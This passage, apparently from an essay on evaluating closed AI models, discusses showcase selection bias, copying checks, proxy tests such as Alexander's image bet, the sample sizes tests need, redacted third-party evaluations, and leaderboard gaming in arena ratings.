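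A good geometry score is also less informative than it was in 2024, since developers can now train for it. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025) used the distance of points from their epipolar lines as a training signal and cut the error by 31 percent. *GeoFlow* (2026) rewarded a model for geometric consistency and roughly halved a similar error on static scenes. The improvement can be real. In the first study, people judged 72 percent of the trained model's videos consistent, up from 54 percent. But if a developer has trained a model for geometric consistency, a good geometry score is weaker evidence that the model does other things well.

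### Checks for copying

A geometry score doesn't show whether a scene is new or copied from training data. If Sora had memorised drone footage of the Amalfi coast, its clip would have reproduced the geometry that a real camera recorded. People often film Amalfi, Big Sur and Santorini, and Li and colleagues did not report checking for copies. Selection may make this problem worse, because a near-copy of a professional photograph is likely to look good and so be chosen for a showcase.

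The simplest check is the reverse image search described earlier, which a tester can also run on several frames of a video. A match is good evidence of copying only if it shares accidental details, such as the same boats in the same positions, because unrelated pictures of Santorini also tend to have white walls and blue domes.

When the training data are known, a nearest-neighbour search is more thorough. As with FID, a program turns each picture into a list of numbers. It then finds the training pictures closest to the generated one, and a person compares them by eye. Pictures of common subjects always have close neighbours, so the tester needs a baseline, such as the same search run on photographs that were not in the training data. If the generated pictures are much closer to their nearest neighbours than these photographs are to theirs, the model is probably copying.

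Outsiders can rarely search all of a model's training data. Google trained Imagen on about 400 million captioned pictures from LAION, a public collection, and about 460 million from its own internal collections. An outsider who found no match in LAION would have searched less than half of Imagen's training pictures.

A reverse image search that finds no match is even less conclusive. Search engines don't index every web page or video frame, and a developer may have trained on licensed footage that was never online. Mirroring or recolouring a picture can hide a match. Both methods can also miss partial copying, where a model combines a figure from one photograph with the background from another.

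Even a perfect search of a showcase would cover only the published outputs. If a tester finds no copies among twelve randomly chosen pictures, the model could still be copying as much as 26 percent of the time. Showcase pictures usually aren't chosen at random, and a careful developer would have removed any copies it noticed before publishing.

### Proofs and a stated denominator

Mathematical proofs are a useful contrast because readers can verify each one without knowing anything about the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model was as closed as Sora was in February 2024, but outsiders could learn considerably more from its outputs.

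Part of the reason is proof checking. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was supplying many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the results. Selection doesn't weaken such a proof, because the theorem is true however many times the model failed before proving it.

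People look at a showcase to learn what the model will draw for them, so a million failed attempts behind the images shown would matter a great deal. By contrast, a solution to an open problem is valuable even if the model never solves another.

Solutions to open problems are also less likely to be copied, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had written down. It may still have found a solution in a paper that specialists had overlooked.

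Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for these results. Lean also can't show who found a proof or how much help the model had. Proofs without a certificate need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

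The other advantage over a gallery is that OpenAI said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 problems the model solved or advanced are therefore about 9.3 percent of those tried. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9 percent of the total. If 42 percent of the 372 have complete certificates, a sceptic who accepts only those would count about 156, or 3.9 percent.

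An earlier release shows how useful it is to know the number of problems attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal model. Those proofs could also be checked, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving, so the release was in effect a showcase.

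The October figures are also incomplete. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, complained the next day that "we know nothing about the failure rate" (*Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, 2026). That overstates the problem, since the total of 4,000 implies that about nine problems in ten produced no posted result. His objection that OpenAI had barely described its procedure was better supported. OpenAI did say that most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If so, OpenAI could have done little of the patient rewording that went into Parti's best pictures. But Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

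The 9.3 percent rate also applies to one particular list of problems. Leech and colleagues compare it with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers have only OpenAI's word for the figure of 4,000, which no proof checker can confirm.

An image developer could fix a list of 4,000 prompts in advance, generate one picture for each, and post every picture it counted as a success. Viewers could then strike out the mistakes, such as a picture of nine apples when the prompt asked for ten. If the developer also posted the failures, viewers could check the total too.

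## Having chosen prompts run by someone who has access

An outsider who wants to see more than the developer's own prompts can arrange a proxy test, in which someone with access runs the outsider's prompts. In 2022 this was the main way for people without access to try their own prompts on DALL·E 2, Imagen and Parti. A proxy test needs little more than one willing employee or invited user. It is also easy to spoil, because the tester, the person at the keyboard and the judges can each select results without meaning to.

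### How to run a proxy test

Most of the work comes before anyone runs the model.

1. Write the prompts before seeing any results, and say what they represent, such as everyday requests or suspected weak points. Settle any ambiguous wording.
2. Fix the number of samples per prompt, the model version and the settings. If the service rewrites prompts, ask for the rewritten text too.
3. Decide what to do if the service refuses a prompt. Prepare any substitute wording in advance, use it for every model in the comparison, and list the refusals separately.
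4. Write the pass rule: which details a picture has to get right, how many of the samples have to get them right, and how many judges have to agree.
5. Ask for every output, at full resolution and in the order in which the model produced it, including the results of any repeat runs.
6. Run the same prompts on a second model, remove any watermarks, shuffle all the pictures together, and give them to judges who don't know which model made which.
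7. Publish the prompts, the pictures, each judge's scores and the date, whatever the result.

It is best to set the pass rule before the pictures arrive, because afterwards the tester knows which rule would favour which model. Anyone who plans to repeat the test on later models should also keep some prompts private, since developers can train on published ones.

The procedure still depends on the honesty of the person with access. If an employee gets a bad batch, runs the prompt again and sends only the second batch, the tester will probably never know. The tester also can't confirm that the pictures came from the announced model rather than a newer internal version.

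### Fourteen hard prompts for DALL·E 2

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested the model with fourteen prompts aimed at what they guessed were its weaknesses. One of the three had recently gained access. They ran each prompt at the default settings, which produced ten pictures. Five of the prompts produced at least one picture that fully satisfied the request, but none produced ten that did.

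Some prompts tested whether DALL·E 2 could keep track of who was doing what. Asked for Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI, it drew official-looking people with bats near government buildings, but nothing close to the scene. Other prompts tested common sense. For "An old man is talking to his parents", it never drew an old man with two even older people. Another prompt asked for an elephant standing behind a tree, with its trunk showing on one side and its back legs on the other. DALL·E 2 did better on this one, drawing it correctly one time in ten.

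The paper doesn't list the five successes, but its descriptions of the results for each prompt show only three clear passes. The other two must be among three doubtful cases. In one, a picture had the seven pieces of pear the prompt asked for, but they couldn't all have come from one pear. In another, a fork was "perhaps" stuck in a pumpkin. In the third, wild turkeys appeared behind a screen that might have belonged to a window instead of a door. Based on the same descriptions, eight of the 140 pictures clearly succeeded, or twelve if the doubtful ones count. Six of the eight came from a single prompt, about a couple in evening wear caught in the rain without umbrellas.

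DALL·E 2 passed five of the fourteen prompts, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 65 percent for its pass rate on prompts of this kind. Marcus and colleagues openly chose difficult prompts. They checked three of their ideas on Google's image search, then dropped two and changed one, because they wanted scenes that weren't easy to find. The result fairly describes how DALL·E 2 handles hard requests, but it is a poor guide to how the model would handle simple ones, such as drawing a birthday card.

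A tester should plan substitute prompts in case the model refuses one. DALL·E 2 refused a prompt about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, probably because it contained the word "war". The replacement described who held which end of the rope without naming the game, which arguably made the prompt harder, because "tug-of-war" conveys the whole arrangement in one word. All ten pictures had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relationships right.

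The first run of the prompt for a couple in the rain produced photographs, which fell under OpenAI's rule against sharing realistic faces, so the team ran it again as an oil painting. Six of the ten photographs were right, and five of the ten paintings. A third run, with a caption that nobody wrote down, gave two correct pictures out of ten. With so few pictures per run, chance alone could easily produce a drop from six to two, so the drop is weak evidence that the wording had an effect.

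The three researchers judged the pictures themselves, knowing which model had made them, and Marcus and Davis were already well-known sceptics. They made up for this by printing nearly all the pictures, with OpenAI's permission, so readers could disagree with them. Like Parti's team, they thought it fair to judge a model by its best picture when an artist is choosing among drafts, but they wanted a much higher standard for systems that people rely on for safety.

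### Public request threads

Some early users of DALL·E 2 took requests from anyone who left a comment. In April 2022 an invited user posted *Playing with DALL·E 2* on the forum LessWrong and ran dozens of readers' prompts. Swimmer963 (2022) did the same in May in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, after spending probably dozens of hours with the model.

On the launch page, OpenAI chose both the prompts and the pictures. In the threads, readers wrote many of the prompts, but the host still decided which to run and which of the ten pictures to post. The April host warned that there was "some cherry picking going on" and that a user might look through dozens of images to find a good one. When a reader asked whether two pictures of a girl in a forest were first attempts, the host replied that both came from the initial ten. On another request, the host reported that DALL·E 2 had succeeded twice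 in ten tries, a kind of figure that the launch page did not give.

OpenAI's rules limited which prompts the host could run and which results the host could show. When a reader asked for "the concept of beauty", the host had to hold back most of the results because they showed the faces of women putting on makeup. The host found these women very realistic and thought an earlier group of poker players barely looked human, but readers could see neither. The filter also refused "22 bucks in a glass of covid", even after "guidelines" replaced "covid". One reader suspected that the problem was 22, which is also a bullet calibre.

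Failures were more likely to appear in the threads than on a launch page, because they were funny or instructive. Swimmer963 spent half an hour trying to get DALL·E 2 to draw two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass. It would draw New York with the ship, or the dogs with their uniforms and spyglasses, but not everything together. It also blended Captain America with Iron Man, though it could draw each alone. Marcus and colleagues cited these experiments as having found the same kinds of problems as their own.

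Half an hour of failed attempts is much better evidence of a weakness than one bad picture, but without a count, the thread shows only that one patient user gave up. If Swimmer963 had recorded 200 failures and no successes from one wording, readers could have put its success rate below about 1.5 percent.

Readers can't estimate an overall success rate from the threads either. People with one free request tend to ask for something strange, such as a checker on recursion or penguins playing poker, so ordinary requests are scarce. The hosts then posted whatever was most interesting. This selection can make the model look better or worse than it is, and nobody recorded enough to tell which.

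### Alexander's bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that a few more months of research would fix DALL·E 2's trouble with compositionality, or combining several things the way a sentence specifies. A commenter called Vitor thought the trouble came from the lack of a real model of the world and would be far harder to solve. They bet $100, on terms that Alexander (2025) reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

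On June 1, 2025, they would run five prompts on the best image model of the day, either themselves or through somebody with access. Alexander would choose the model, which would generate ten pictures per prompt. A prompt would pass if at least one picture was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three of the five to pass. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

| Scene and style | DALL·E 2, 2022, scored by Alexander | Imagen, 2022, scored by Alexander | Imagen, 2022, scored by Surge AI | DALL·E 3, 2024, scored by Surge AI | GPT-4o, 2025, scored by Alexander |
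|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth (stained glass) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting) | Fail | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 | Pass |
| Child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail (digital art) | Fail | Pass | Raters split 5 to 5 | 0 of 10 | Pass |
| Astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick (3D render) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Pass |
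| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball (pixel art) | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 | Pass |

The design was careful by the standards of most informal tests. It fixed the prompts, the number of samples, the pass rule and the judge three years in advance. But it left open what to do if a model refused to draw people, who should be wearing the top hat, and whether early attempts counted.

### Imagen in September 2022

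Google hadn't released Imagen or Parti, so Alexander asked around for someone who could run the prompts. A reader of the blog who worked at Google got permission from the company and ran them. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots, but the filter still rejected a surprising number of the prompts.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Imagen passed three prompts, Parti two, and DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. Parti got a third prompt right in its eleventh picture, but Alexander didn't count it because someone had gone past the agreed limit of ten.

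The scoring was less strict. Alexander knew which model had made each picture and had bet money on the result. He refused to count DALL·E 2's picture of a farmer in front of a cathedral, admitting to being "unkind". But he accepted Imagen's robot in a little hat as a farmer, because asking for a robot had made the prompt harder. Each decision is defensible, but together they apply a stricter standard to DALL·E 2, the older model.

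After readers complained, Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters judge the same pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, and five accepted the best llama. The other five doubted that the globe by the llama's rump was a bell, that it was attached to the llama, or that the rider looked like a child. Nobody accepted any of the foxes or farmers. Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt clearly passed.

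The score depends heavily on how many raters have to agree. If all ten must accept a picture, Imagen scores 0 out of 5, because one rater rejected even the best cat picture, thinking it didn't look like an oil painting or a factory. If a majority must accept it, Imagen scores 1, and if half is enough, it scores 2. Alexander, the only judge, gave it 3 and won the bet. The terms required the picture to be correct in every detail but didn't specify who would decide that.

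Ten raters are also a small sample. If five out of ten accept a picture, the share of all similar raters who would accept it could be from 19 to 81 percent. For seven out of ten, the range is 35 to 93 percent. Only the cat picture, which nine out of ten raters accepted, had clear majority support, with a range of 55 to nearly 100 percent.

Surge AI also showed raters some of the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the published guesses, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a farmer in a cathedral, and one person described the llama's bell as being around its neck. This is a good way to catch details that a judge sees only because the prompt mentions them. It's too strict as a pass rule, though, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. The raters may also have seen smaller copies than Alexander did, and Surge AI acknowledged that lipstick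 might be visible at a higher resolution.

In the most informative check, Surge AI also ran the robot prompts on DALL·E 2 and asked 20 raters to compare the two sets of images without knowing which model made which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E 2 on two, a much closer result than Alexander's three to nothing. DALL·E 2's wins included the farmer, which Alexander had counted for Imagen. One of Imagen's wins was the cat, where raters disagreed about whether the robot or the cat should wear the hat. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

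### Objections to the 2022 test

In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) argued that five prompts were far too few and that one success in ten was a generous pass mark that no school exam would use. He also objected that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best result, which made a lucky success more likely. Marcus noted that an established test, Winoground, already existed. Its 1,600 items include captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants".

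The sample size is the strongest of these points. Imagen passed three of five prompts, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent for its pass rate. That result is consistent with Imagen failing five in six such prompts or passing nearly all of them.

Marcus went too far in writing that three out of five isn't "much evidence of anything at all". He compared the result to a coin landing heads three times in five, which happens quite often, but a coin is the wrong comparison because DALL·E 2 had failed all five prompts. A model with only a 10 percent chance of passing each prompt would pass three or more out of five less than 1 percent of the time. Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had forgotten to test Midjourney, which leaves four. The chance that at least one of four such models would do this well is still only about 3.4 percent, so three genuine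 passes would have been decent evidence that Imagen's chance per prompt was above 10 percent. The scoring was a much bigger problem. Surge AI counted only one pass, and a model with a 10 percent chance per prompt gets at least one out of five 41 percent of the time, so that count provides almost no evidence.

A tester would have had to adapt Winoground to use it on Imagen, because it tests whether a model can match captions with pictures, while Imagen draws pictures from captions. Using Winoground's captions as prompts and having people judge the results would still have been a far larger test than five prompts.

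Marcus also objected that Google had accepted prompts from a friendly writer while ignoring sceptics. Marcus had repeatedly asked for access to Imagen and got no answer. Tristan Thrush, Winoground's lead author, had offered to help Google run the benchmark and had heard nothing for almost four months.

Alexander replied in *Open Thread 242* that Google had not tricked anyone. The employee had asked permission and run the prompts exactly as requested, and accusing the company of deception would only discourage it from helping amateurs again. Google had sent all ten pictures per prompt, and Alexander had published four of them, chosen to include the best. Alexander wrote that the other six didn't change much, but readers couldn't check that. Alexander still thought the result was "some evidence" of progress, but accepted that Marcus had a point about how little five examples can prove.

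Alexander's account addresses the charge of deception but not the complaint about access. Google could refuse any test it expected its model to fail, and outsiders would see only the tests it allowed. This would make the model look better than it is even if no employee cheated. A tester can limit the problem a little by announcing the test before asking for access, so that a refusal also becomes public.

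Vitor didn't concede in 2022 and came to think the terms had been too generous, because judging only the best of ten pictures made the model's task too easy. But Vitor had agreed to the terms and wouldn't pull out. Vitor also defended the bet as a way to state an intuition so that it could be shown wrong, not to settle the scientific question.

### From DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Edwin Chen, 2024) reports that Surge AI repeated the test on two newer models in January 2024. Five raters judged ten pictures per prompt from each model. Midjourney got none of its 50 right. DALL·E 3 passed two prompts, one short of a win, with nine good pictures for the cat prompt and two for the farmer prompt. The other farmer pictures failed mainly because the basketballs looked orange.

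Two of the astronaut pictures came close to matching the prompt, and Edwin Chen showed them to people who hadn't seen it. They said the fox in one was wearing red lipstick but floating in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one viewer took the red at its mouth for a cherry and another for its tongue. This is a better use of blind description than the 2022 version because it tests a specific doubt about a particular picture.

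The strict judging surprised people who had bet on the outcome. The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. Users elsewhere had put the chance at 62 percent, and some were furious when the answer was no. Predicting how a judge will interpret "holding" or "red" takes a different skill from predicting how good the models will be.

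Late in 2024, a LessWrong reader tried the prompts on Google's Imagen 3 and described the results in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*. The reader thought three of the four llama pictures were right and found the results convincing. Alexander would have given three passes to a test from that December, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score and let the bet run its full length.

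On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then generated images in ChatGPT. By Alexander's count, it passed all five on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

This result was much stronger than the bet required. Five successes from five single pictures put the average success rate on such prompts above about 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With ten pictures per prompt, a model can pass with a far lower rate. But nobody repeated the blind judging of 2022 and 2024, and the ball's colour, which had made most of DALL·E 3's farmer pictures fail, was again a matter of opinion.

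Vitor conceded but complained, as Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390*, that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limits, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander accepted this and apologised. Alexander's victory post had said that the two of them "agreed" on the robots. Everyone with a stake in the result needs to consent to a substitution, and their consent is much easier to get before anyone has seen the pictures.

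### Did GPT-4o pass because the prompts were public?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, or a developer could have trained on pictures made to match them. Marcus also found new failures within a few minutes. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on a prompt for five characters lined up on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

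Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and pointed to a reader's example. The victory post had also reported that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt combining the fox, the lipstick, the basketball and the raven with a newspaper announcing the win.

New prompts are the right way to test for contamination, but one example from a reader isn't enough. A better test would mix the original five prompts with 50 new ones on the same pattern (a style, a place, two or three objects and one unusual detail). If GPT-4o passed the old ones every time and the new ones half the time, Marcus's suspicion would look right. If it did equally well on both, the publicity probably made no difference.

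Marcus's examples are open to the opposite criticism, because he went looking for failures. They refute the claim of mastery but don't show how often GPT-4o fails. Even on the stage prompt, four failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 53 percent.

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To settle it fairly, they would first have to define "easy", for instance as at least five failures among the first 50 prompts a stranger writes in an hour.

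### How many prompts a test needs

A weak model can pass a best-of-ten rule. A model that draws a scene correctly only 6.7 percent of the time has an even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. If it had that rate on all five of Alexander's prompts, it would also have had an even chance of meeting the terms of the bet. If all ten pictures had to be correct, a model would need a success rate of 93.3 percent to pass half the time.

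Failing all ten doesn't prove much either, so a near miss on a five-prompt test may be due to chance. No successes in ten pictures is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. DALL·E 3 got no successes on three of the five prompts in 2024. If its true rate on each of those was 5 percent, it would fail all 30 pictures about 21 percent of the time, so Surge AI's result would be unremarkable. But in a fresh set of 30, at least one of the three prompts would pass about 79 percent of the time, and if the cat and the farmer passed again, Alexander would have won.

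More pictures per prompt don't fix this, because prompts differ so much. DALL·E 3's scores of 9, 2, 0, 0 and 0 average 22 percent. Treating the 50 pictures as independent gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But a different set of five prompts could easily have had two more like the cat, or none. Accounting for the spread between prompts raises the standard error to about 17 points. Using fifty prompts with one picture each would reduce it to about 6 points with the same total number of pictures.

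A comparison between two models depends on the prompts that one passes and the other fails. By Alexander's scoring, Imagen beat DALL·E 2 on three prompts and lost on none. If two equally good models differed on three prompts, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. The chance of one model winning every such prompt falls below 5 percent only when there are at least six.

The table shows roughly how many prompts each model needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, with one picture per prompt.

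| True success rates of the two models | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 24 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |

These figures assume that the models' results are unrelated. If both models run the same prompts and tend to do badly on the same ones, fewer prompts are needed. For a gap of 10 points, about 155 are enough instead of 388 if the models' results differ on only one prompt in five. Five prompts can reveal a huge difference, such as the one between DALL·E 2 and GPT-4o. On the table's assumptions, DrawBench, with about 200 prompts, can detect gaps of roughly 14 points, and PartiPrompts can detect gaps of about 5.

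In April 2022, DALL·E 2 took about 20 seconds to return ten pictures, so someone with access could have run 388 prompts in a little over two hours if no quota applied. Finding several people to judge the results would have taken longer.

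## Arrangements that give outside evaluators access, and what each one verifies

A proxy test depends on one insider being willing to help and honest about sending everything back. More formal arrangements rely on rules instead of goodwill. A developer can invite users to a preview, let a specialist evaluator test the model before release, or enter it in a public arena where strangers vote on its outputs. It can also attach to each output a technical proof of which model produced it. A dishonest developer could still get a false claim past any of these arrangements, but which claim would go undetected depends on the arrangement.

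| Arrangement | Who chooses the prompts | Who sees all the outputs | Who may publish | A false claim that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited preview | The invited users, within house rules | The developer; each user sees only their own | The users, within the developer's sharing rules | "The pictures people are posting are typical" |
| Contracted testing | The evaluator | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator, often subject to redaction or a veto | "The product on sale is the model they tested" |
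| Blind public arena | The voters | The arena's operator | The operator, for released models | "This was the only version we entered" |
| Proof of origin | Whoever sends the request | Whoever runs the model | Anyone who holds an output and its proof | "This was our first attempt" |

### Previews and contracted tests

In an invited preview, outsiders write their own prompts and see the failed outputs, but the developer picks the outsiders. Those who hope to keep their access have a reason to post only the good results. The developer can also restrict what they share. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora protested by publishing a web page that let anyone use the model, and OpenAI shut off the access within hours. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it. If so, the preview clips that reached the public had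 been selected in much the same way as the showcase.

A contracted evaluator is usually a specialist who designs the tests and keeps every result, and the contract determines how much anyone else learns. The best-documented recent examples concern language models, but the same terms would work for an image model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not its measurements.

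When a developer can veto a review, readers can't tell from the published reviews alone whether there were harsher ones, because a vetoed review might leave no trace. METR does publish unfavourable findings, though. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey behind it had too small a sample and badly framed questions.

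In October 2026 Anthropic announced a looser arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the first large result three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated whether Anthropic had begun to improve its models faster, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

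METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It based this partly on scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

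Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. We know this because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Without that right, readers might have taken the published evidence for all the evidence.

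The rest depends on how much readers trust METR, which acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. METR took no payment and publicly disagreed with its host, which are both good reasons to trust it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

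There are also reasons for caution, most of which METR disclosed itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR depends on developers for access and noted that criticising redactions could reduce that access. The stakes were also high for Anthropic because, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

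An evaluator with the same access to a closed image model could report that the model satisfied 61 of 100 prompts but be forbidden to show the images. Readers would again have to rely on the score and the evaluator's reputation. An image-model developer would have a harder time justifying the redactions, though, because a hundred sample images seem unlikely to speed up a competitor's research.

### How a blind arena turns votes into ratings

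A blind arena collects judgments from the public, so readers don't have to rely on a single evaluator. A visitor to an image arena types a prompt, and two models each return a picture. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted for the better picture or declared a tie. Neither developer chooses the prompt, and the visitor can't favour a famous name unless they recognise a model's usual style.

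The operator then has to turn a large number of votes, between many different pairs, into one ranking. Simply counting wins would reward a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena for language models, therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking players of games and sports. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that A beats B with probability

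P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer then looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change how probable the votes are.

Suppose model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B, not counting ties. Its odds of winning are 640 to 360, and 400 × log₁₀(640/360) is 100, so the formula puts A 100 points above B. With that many votes, the 95 percent margin of error is about 22 points either way. If B wins 60 percent of its votes against C, it rates 70 points above C. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 72.7 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

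That prediction assumes quality can be measured on a single scale. If C is excellent at lettering, it may beat A on posters and lose everywhere else, which a single number can't represent. Small leads also mean less than they appear to, since a model 20 points ahead of its nearest rival wins only about 53 votes in 100 against it.

Like the raters' preferences on DrawBench, arena ratings don't give a success rate. Voters also can't see whether a developer's server generates several images for each request and returns only the one a reranker scores highest.

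### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Companies can also use best-of-N selection to raise their arena ratings, choosing among whole models instead of pictures. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels and published a score only for the one they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta had 27 private versions in the arena and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret pictures. Google had ten, and no academic laboratory had any.

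To see how much this could help, the team entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the operator. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, so a company that entered both and published only the better score would have ranked nine places higher than with the other version.

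Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their paper gives conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions in the summary, but about 50 points from testing twenty in the main text. The simulated gain depends almost entirely on the assumed spread of the versions' scores. Gaining 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and gaining 50 from twenty requires about 27.

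LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It called the variance in the simulation arbitrary and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It added that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. It also denied that the policy favoured large companies or was secret, and said it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. By LMArena's count, Cohere, where many of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s researchers worked, had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. The paper disclosed that Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

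LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is about right. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. But LMArena's reply about the identical copies doesn't answer the objection, because a company that enters many versions and keeps the luckiest benefits from the margin of error. With margins as wide as in that experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points, which can raise a model several places in a crowded ranking.

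The larger gains come from versions that actually differ. LMArena considers testing these legitimate because it helps a company find its best model. This is a fair argument if customers get that model and if "best" means more than best at pleasing arena voters. Llama 4 did not meet the first condition, because Meta entered a chat-tuned version in the arena and released a different one. On the second condition, Singh and colleagues found that adding arena conversations to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so its results are not evidence about human votes.

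### What the arena's rules are now

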